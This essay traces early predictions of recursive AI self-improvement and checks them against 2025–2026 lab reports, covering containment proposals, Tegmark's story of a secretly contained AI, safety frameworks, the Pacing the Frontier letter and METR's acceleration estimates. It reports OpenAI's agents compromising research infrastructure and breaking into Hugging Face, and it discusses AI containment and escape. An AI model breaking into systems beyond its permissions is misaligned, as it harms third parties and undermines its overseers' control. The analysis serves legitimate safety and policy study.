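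Bostrom thought that a project designed to be secret from the start would be hard to find. Its managers could pass it off as ordinary software development, and only highly skilled people who read the code would discover its purpose. A government would have enough of these people to check only a few suspected projects. He also knew of technical secrets that had lasted for years, such as the methods that British government cryptographers had known since the early 1970s and that other researchers published in 1976 and 1978. A few people can keep a mathematical idea secret more easily than a company can hide thousands of staff and a building full of computers. But the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, so size alone does not rule out secrecy, at least for a government at war.

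Tegmark's 2017 book *Life 3.0* includes a story about a secret AI project, and Nautilus reprinted the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. A team called the Omegas works inside a company whose other employees consider them dreamers. The Omegas accept Good's argument, so they build an AI called Prometheus to be extraordinary at one job, programming AI systems. They start it at nine on a Friday morning, after telling their families they are on a company retreat. Prometheus finishes its first redesign of itself by ten, and by two in the afternoon its fifth version has astonished them. For years afterwards they sell its films and inventions through shell companies without revealing that it exists, and they end up running the world.

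OpenAI made a more modest forecast about itself in its 2018 Charter. It was publishing most of its research at the time, but it expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. An outsider who sees a company stop publishing cannot easily tell whether it did so for these reasons or for commercial advantage.

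The Charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with good values that comes close to building highly capable AI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This promise would be hard to keep if projects were secret, because OpenAI could judge that chance only if it knew a good deal about its competitor's work.

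### Sealed computers and human approval

In early 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman wrote two blog posts about what he called superhuman machine intelligence. Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, suggested safeguards that regulators could require once development had passed "a certain checkpoint":

- Developers would work only on airgapped computers, which have no connection to any network.
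- Self-improving software would need human intervention before it could move on to each new iteration.
- Outside experts would review certain parts of the code.

Altman was not very optimistic that these measures would stop anything except accidents, because he thought people would always be the weak link. He referred to thought experiments in which a confined AI has to talk its way out. Vinge had seen the same difficulty in Drexler's plan for confinement. Altman also did not specify the checkpoint, so a regulator who adopted his list would still have had to decide when to apply it. He thanked Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, among others for reading drafts.

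The Omegas in Tegmark's story take containment further than Altman proposed. Prometheus has no internet connection, so they give it a stored copy of much of the web to learn from. It can send messages and documents only to a computer they control. When they sell simple services that run on rented computers, they put each program Prometheus has written inside a simulated machine with one way in and one way out. A program that transcribes speech, for example, receives a single audio file and returns a single text. The Omegas then erase its memory and reinstall it from scratch.

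This caution makes them give up the whole software market, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They want to sell computer games, but a game needs full access to the player's computer, and they cannot be sure what a complicated program by Prometheus would do there, so they make films instead. Real AI companies made the opposite choice. Software is one of the main things their systems produce, and customers run it on their own machines.

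Bostrom imagined containing the researchers as well as the machine. He wrote that scientists in an international project to build superintelligence might have to live in isolation and communicate with the rest of the world through one carefully checked channel. Writing in 2014, he thought security this tight might be almost impossible at the time, but that better surveillance and lie detection could change that. Asilomar principle 22, published three years later, was much less specific.

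### Control by governments

Good had wanted the United Nations to control the first ultraintelligent machine. Bostrom expected that governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. He thought a powerful state might also take a foreign project through espionage, theft, kidnapping or conquest, or destroy one it could not take. The Omegas' chief executive likewise warns them that governments would do almost anything to shut them down or steal their code.

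Governments would first have to notice a promising AI project. Bostrom saw little sign in 2014 that intelligence agencies were looking for one. He thought they would probably start when prestigious scientists commonly believed there was a substantial chance that superintelligence was near. Even then they might fail, because officials could dismiss the subject as hype or treat it as taboo, and industry could lobby to protect its profits. He also pointed out that AI research required only a personal computer, which made it harder to monitor than projects with a lot of physical equipment. Monitoring has since become easier, because the leading companies now train their models in large data centres.

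Altman wanted governments to regulate AI development rather than take it over. Companies would regularly show officials what their systems could do, without having to explain how. He noted that governments had classified privately developed knowledge before, citing SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium. But he thought the United States would need a new agency for AI, because the technology industry no longer trusted the government.

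### Reasons to expect openness

Hanson had doubted since 2008 that a secretive project could keep up with the rest of the world. Developers, like Vinge's imaginary researchers, may also leave their work unguarded because they do not recognise what it is. Altman similarly wrote in his first post of 2015 that progress might be so gradual that people would barely notice it, though he thought it might also suddenly "go vertical".

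Others accepted that secrecy was possible but doubted that it was wise. A post on the Future of Life Institute's website, written about a year after OpenAI's launch started a debate on openness, argued that complete secrecy and complete openness would both be very bad. Secrecy could let one organisation decide the values of a powerful AI, and openness could give the AI to people who would misuse it. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) judged that more openness would be mostly good for society in the short term, but that its longer-term effects were complex. It also distinguished between openness about source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. AI companies have since been open about some of these and closed about others.

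### Goals announced in public

OpenAI announced its goal of building an "automated research intern" in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on 6 September that, by the company's own measurements, it had reached the goal. OpenAI defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also announced a plan for an automated researcher in 2028. It described the aim as "enabling iterative improvements", with the system still working under human supervision.

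Some of the tools are on sale to the public, including Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI's own staff use. The Omegas sold what Prometheus made but never gave customers access to a system that could program AI, whereas anyone with a subscription can ask Codex to help build such a system.

Smaller groups have been open too. Fortune reported in June 2025 that the team behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, which included the start-up Sakana AI, had published its research. A year later, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) described companies raising hundreds of millions because they believed a breakthrough in self-improving AI was near.

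OpenAI went further in September and called for a law that would require it and its competitors to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It admitted that it did not yet know how to safely reach a fully self-improving system with the right goals. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay about the growing dangers the same weekend, calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Pachocki also wrote in the essay, on OpenAI's website, that he strongly expected the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

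Developers announce their goals but hide their methods from rivals. OpenAI said it would balance openness about its progress against the need to protect security and proprietary information. The Charter's forecast was therefore partly right, as was the general idea that developers would hide things from rivals. They may not hide their methods very well, however. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the United States might run such a project securely, warned that research at the country's leading laboratories was vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by China.

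### What the restrictions cover

AI companies restrict their most capable systems, but often for reasons other than self-improvement. The exceptions are thresholds in their safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do when a model becomes dangerously capable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's stated worry is that a self-improving model could make it harder for people to stay in control. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, also included a category for machine-learning research.

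One test for OpenAI's upper threshold, called Critical, is whether AI has made progress from one generation of models to the next five times faster for several months. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that this threshold would be reached too late. If "several months" means six, developers would have made two and a half years of progress at the old speed before they had to act. The post compares this with Anthropic's use of a twofold speedup, which would allow one year of progress over the same six months. It also objects that OpenAI did not define a generation of progress precisely, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category in which no outside evaluator had tested GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's models.

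These are fair criticisms, particularly the last one, since the company that wants the automated researcher also decides whether it has built one that is too fast. An earlier post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how it would respond to a model at the Critical level in any category.

Closed weights are a different kind of restriction. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. Companies that keep the weights to themselves protect their investment and make misuse harder. But customers can still use the model for AI research through the company's service, so closed weights do little to stop AI from improving AI. Not all of the companies want to make closed weights compulsory, either. Willison quotes Anthropic as saying that it had never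 advocated a ban on open weights, though it did want a crackdown on rivals that copy a model's abilities by training on huge numbers of its answers.

Governments have begun to decide who may use new models. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, because officials found it had similar capabilities. This is state control, though far short of the nationalisation that Bostrom expected. Export controls limit who may receive a technology, so they are a poor way to limit what a company does with its own model inside its laboratory.

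In Tegmark's story, the Omegas build containment for their AI before they switch it on, but OpenAI strengthened its containment only after its agents had escaped. In July 2026, OpenAI learned that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training tasks and restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release.

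On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. From then on, staff could run Astra only in research environments with higher security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about cyberattacks as the main reasons for the new safeguards, and added that rapid progress in OpenAI's own research had made the work more urgent. The main reason for Astra's tighter security was thus the risk of cyberattacks, with self-improvement in the background.

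### Pacing the Frontier

The clearest attempt to restrict automated AI research itself is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories from the leading AI companies on the first day, including Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total later passed 1,300. The signatories wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development".

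Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) and stresses that the signatories want to prepare a way of coordinating in case the world needs one. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. An early count that Mowshowitz quotes, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, put the signatories at about 4 per cent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signatories include chief scientists and company founders.

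Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter understated the danger. He particularly objected to the phrase "security measures", because he considered such measures useless against machines that had really begun to improve themselves. Altman had expressed a milder form of that doubt about his own safeguards in 2015. Soares's criticism weakens the phrase more than the signatories' request for more time, which does not depend on security measures that could contain a superhuman machine.

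Bostrom's condition for governments to start paying attention had arguably been met by then, because prestigious scientists were openly saying that automated AI research might be close, rather than waiting for intelligence agencies to discover their projects. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language.

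### Why the work stayed in the open

Developers who plan to seal off an AI when it starts to improve itself have to recognise that moment. The Omegas could, because they had chosen when it would start. Real systems became useful to programmers a little at a time, and no version was so different from the last that its makers had an obvious reason to withdraw it. Fortune reported that in June 2025 Altman called the way AI was helping researchers "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but stressed that this was not the same as a system updating its own code without people. In a blog post that month, which Fortune later summarised, he argued that the great change would come gradually and that new abilities would become routine.

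OpenAI came to treat gradual release as a safety measure. Its 2026 principles, as quoted by Index.vn, say that society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability. On this view, developing AI in a sealed laboratory is dangerous because the public would encounter the result all at once.

Companies also had financial reasons not to keep their AI secret. From the first weekend, Prometheus earned more than two dollars for every dollar the Omegas spent on rented computers, so they never needed customers for the AI itself. A system that can help a programmer but cannot run a business earns money only if the company lets programmers use it. Companies also need investors for years before they have an automated researcher, and it is hard to raise hundreds of millions for a secret project.

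Competition can encourage secrecy, but it also discourages caution. Bostrom described a model in which several teams divide their effort between speed and safety. If all the teams are equally able, the one that takes the fewest precautions wins, so each has a reason to cut its precautions until none takes any. Adding teams makes the race more dangerous. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Tegmark told Fortune that this was part of a "race to the bottom". *Pacing the Frontier* described the same competitive pressure when it said that no company or country wanted to slow down alone.

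In Bostrom's model, the race also becomes more dangerous when the teams know how far ahead or behind they are. This counts against public progress reports like the one OpenAI published in September. But the model leaves out voters and governments, who can't intervene in a race they know nothing about.

Developers also did not have just one machine to lock away, and the restrictions on Astra are an unusually direct test of this. In the week after OpenAI moved Astra to more secure environments, the computing power it used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2 per cent. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop. By these figures, total computing power for reinforcement learning fell by only about 2 per cent. Researchers had mostly moved their experiments to models that the new rules did not cover. OpenAI concluded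 that people who want to control the pace of AI should also consider what happens to the computing power that a restriction frees.

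## The early conditions and the AI systems of 2025 and 2026

By autumn 2026, companies openly trying to automate AI research were also publishing figures on how much of it AI already did. Good, Yudkowsky, Hanson and Hawking had no such figures when they described the conditions that would make AI dangerous, but readers can now check those conditions against some evidence.

Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the models it is measuring. The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data. But Anthropic could remove confidential information from the public version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other outsiders cannot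 fully check METR's conclusions.

The table keeps to the early wording, because a looser or stricter version often changes the answer.

| Condition | Early wording | Met by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes the code of AI | Yudkowsky, 1999: an AI that understands and rewrites its own source code | Yes for the software used to build models, no for the model itself |
| A machine designs a better machine | Good, 1958 and 1965; Hawking, 2015: better than people at designing AI | No, except for parts of the work |
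| An AI can do AI theory | Yudkowsky, 2008: able to write its own AI textbooks | Not in the most direct test so far |
| AI improves without human help | Hawking, 2015 | No |
| Improvement speeds up | Hawking, 2014: at "an ever increasing rate" | Probably faster, but too early to call it ever increasing |
| AI does most of the improving | Bostrom, 2014: crossover | Probably not, but the estimates are too rough to rule it out |
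| One project pulls far ahead | Hanson, 2014: it innovates faster than everyone else combined | No sign of it |
| An ultraintelligent machine exists | Good, 1965: far beyond any person in every intellectual activity | No |

### AI that writes the code of AI

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts only lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude, and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest, so people probably wrote well under 20 per cent.

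Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, however. The typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code did jobs that people would otherwise have left undone. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, but without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left the errors unfixed.

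Yudkowsky set a stricter condition, that an AI edit itself. Much of what a language model can do depends on its weights, which nobody writes line by line. Claude writes software that helps Anthropic train and run models, so it can change the process that produces its successor, but it does not edit itself as Yudkowsky imagined.

The arrangement is closer to a stage he described in 2002, in which an AI would do a significant share of the work but almost all the progress would still come from the programmers' ideas. In 2026, an Anthropic employee described the company in very similar terms, saying that "humans have ideas" and that the models carry them out and test them about ten times faster than before.

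### A machine that designs a better machine

The public claim closest to what Good described in 1958 came from OpenAI in July 2026. The company said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page technical description of the models does not mention this contribution. Even if the claim is accurate, helping to train a smaller model falls short of designing a better one.

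AI already surpasses people at some parts of the work of improving AI. Anthropic asks each new model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI, without failing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how inefficient the original code was, and that real training would not speed up by as much.

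On this one task, Claude easily meets Hawking's condition. But people chose the goal, the starting code and the checks, much as they set the options for Google's architecture search. Anthropic says large gaps remain when Claude has to choose its own goals.

Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark as writing that each version of Claude "could be built by the version before it". Clark presented this as something that might happen in the near future, so Good's condition is unmet.

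### An AI that can do AI theory

A language model trained on the research literature could probably write a respectable AI textbook today without the understanding that Yudkowsky's test was meant to reveal. Giving the model an open research question is a better way to test for that understanding.

Kirgis and colleagues tested this with two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so AI agents could not look up the answers. For each paper, the team gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central research question, six days, $3,000 to run the language model, further credit for experiments, and web access. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing for the conference.

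The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the human authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but tested them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the money unspent. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

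Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results, but developers have since released stronger models. Still, these tests are better evidence than the earlier reports of AI-written papers passing peer review, because a developer can submit many papers and announce only the successes, and conference reviewing is partly luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results suggested that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

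Anthropic's own experiments had more favourable results. In one, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours of work, for about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

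In another test, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. The test favoured the models because Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when the researcher went wrong. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the same Claude judged the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time.

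The agents in these experiments did well when they had a score to improve and badly when they had to decide what would count as a good answer. Theoretical work depends heavily on such decisions, so the evidence suggests that the models of mid-2026 had not met Yudkowsky's condition.

### Improvement without human help

In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish a measure of how much of its research and development Claude handles. By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). The figure had been below 1 per cent in February. According to Eastmoney's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial site, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work but was not fully autonomous in any part that Anthropic measured. Anthropic used its own models for these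 ratings, so the rise is more informative than the exact percentages.

People are still closely involved even when agents do most of the work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that in March 2026, Anthropic's agents worked more total hours than its staff for the first time. Yet the agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer a question, make a decision or approve something.

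The time agents spend waiting for people's answers gives a company a strong reason to remove people from the process. An agent that works only a fifth of the time could do up to five times as much if it never had to wait. But without those answers, the work may stop being useful. Kirgis and colleagues left two agents alone for six days with no such delays, and neither produced an acceptable paper.

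Dario Amodei wrote in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In June his company, Anthropic, had written "We are not there yet". The statements may be compatible, because Anthropic was writing about full autonomy, and a process can begin long before it is complete. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, observe that some people use the term for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology.

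By Hawking's wording in 2015, which required improvement without human help, the condition is not met.

### A faster rate of improvement

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

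The result depends on how METR analyses the scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less specialised in doing well on tests than its rivals' models.

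Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI improving AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could invent such a technique and speed up progress without AI improving AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the cause of faster progress at Anthropic, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed heavily in late 2025.

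METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. AI's share of all progress would be smaller, so this estimate does not put Anthropic well past Bostrom's crossover. If progress used to run at 1 unit a year and now runs at 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, or 40 per cent of the total. If progress had instead tripled, AI's share would be about 53 per cent, just past the crossover. This rough calculation ignores whatever AI was already contributing before October 2025, and Bostrom was counting effort while METR was counting results, so Anthropic could be on either side of the crossover.

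Staff surveys also suggest a large effect, but they are weak evidence. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the real gain was somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions. METR's own research had found that people struggle to judge such gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by the autumn, staff with access to Anthropic's best unreleased model claimed to be about 12 times as productive. If research had sped up by even roughly that much, the pace of progress should have far more than doubled.

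METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It may be sensible to act on that threshold, but it is Anthropic's own, and crossing it does not meet any condition set by Good or Hawking.

Progress that doubled in speed within about a year is equally consistent with the beginning of Hawking's "ever increasing rate" and with a single speedup followed by a decade at constant speed.

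### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and dispute it. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if people added no more staff, computers or other resources. Their answer multiplies three quantities:

- **The return to research:** the more efficient training methods that researchers get from more research. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
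- **The effect of better methods on AI:** the number of points by which the Epoch index rises when training becomes more efficient. They estimate it at 6.5, so methods that are 10 per cent more efficient add about 0.6 points.
- **The effect of better AI on research:** the amount of extra research effort that each additional point on the index provides.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. With the first two quantities at 1 and 6.5, each point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent to reach that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues then estimate the actual increase. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff said, each point has raised research effort by about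 9 per cent, and the product is about 0.56. The product has much the same role as Yudkowsky's *k*, and at that level the feedback would die away without growing help from outside.

They call the calculation very rough, and some of its inputs date from 2024. They also think that the value of each point has been rising. In the later survey, staff claimed twice the gain from the unreleased model that they had claimed from Mythos 5 a few months before. By the same formula, a real doubling would pass the threshold if the new model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But the survey answers came partly from informal polls, and an engineer who works twice as fast does not double the pace of research if the experiments still need the same computers.

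A faster pace would not settle whether AI progress feeds on itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which progress can feed on itself before anyone can see it accelerating, and can also be rapid without feeding on itself. Which case applies depends on how strong the feedback is compared with how quickly further progress gets harder.

Forecasts based on this evidence differ widely. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck before then. METR did not see evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months either, but it said that it was not confident and that its view had changed several times as it learned more. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible bottlenecks: experiments may run short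 of computing power, agents may use up the easy improvements, and local opposition may stop data centre construction, as it did for at least 20 projects in the first three months of 2026.

They also warn that AI might get rapidly better at the measurable parts of its own research without getting much better at anything else. That would fit the results of Kirgis and colleagues. It would also make a simple extrapolation from test scores misleading, since the scores could keep accelerating after broader progress had slowed. To choose between these forecasts, outsiders would most need to see METR's evidence on bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted much of it.

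Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish took a position between the two. In a reply printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say by how much. He added that METR did not think AI could yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, though METR expected the pace could increase further by default.

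### One project far ahead of the rest

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, not with the rest of the industry, so the company's faster progress does not meet Hanson's condition.

Anthropic's rivals do not seem to be falling far behind. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* describes Anthropic as taking the lead earlier in 2026, with OpenAI close behind by some measures. Businesses that did not need the best model for every task were also turning to cheap Chinese open-weight models. Sales are an imperfect guide to ability, but a company whose customers can switch to a competitor is not in the position of UberTool, the firm Hanson imagined.

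Unreleased models make the condition harder to judge. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026 and used them in its own research while the public had only older ones. Other companies may have unreleased models too, and outsiders cannot compare them. McCandlish defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, the methods had not yet leaked, and Hanson counted leaks among the things that keep rivals at similar levels.

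### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good's 1965 definition is the easiest to judge, because a machine fails to meet it if any person matches the machine in even one intellectual activity. The agents of 2026 did not meet it, since people were still better at choosing a research question, designing a convincing study and knowing when to start again.

The systems of 2026 also have no clear place on Good's scale from the lizard to Newton, because they are far ahead of people at some tasks and well behind at others.
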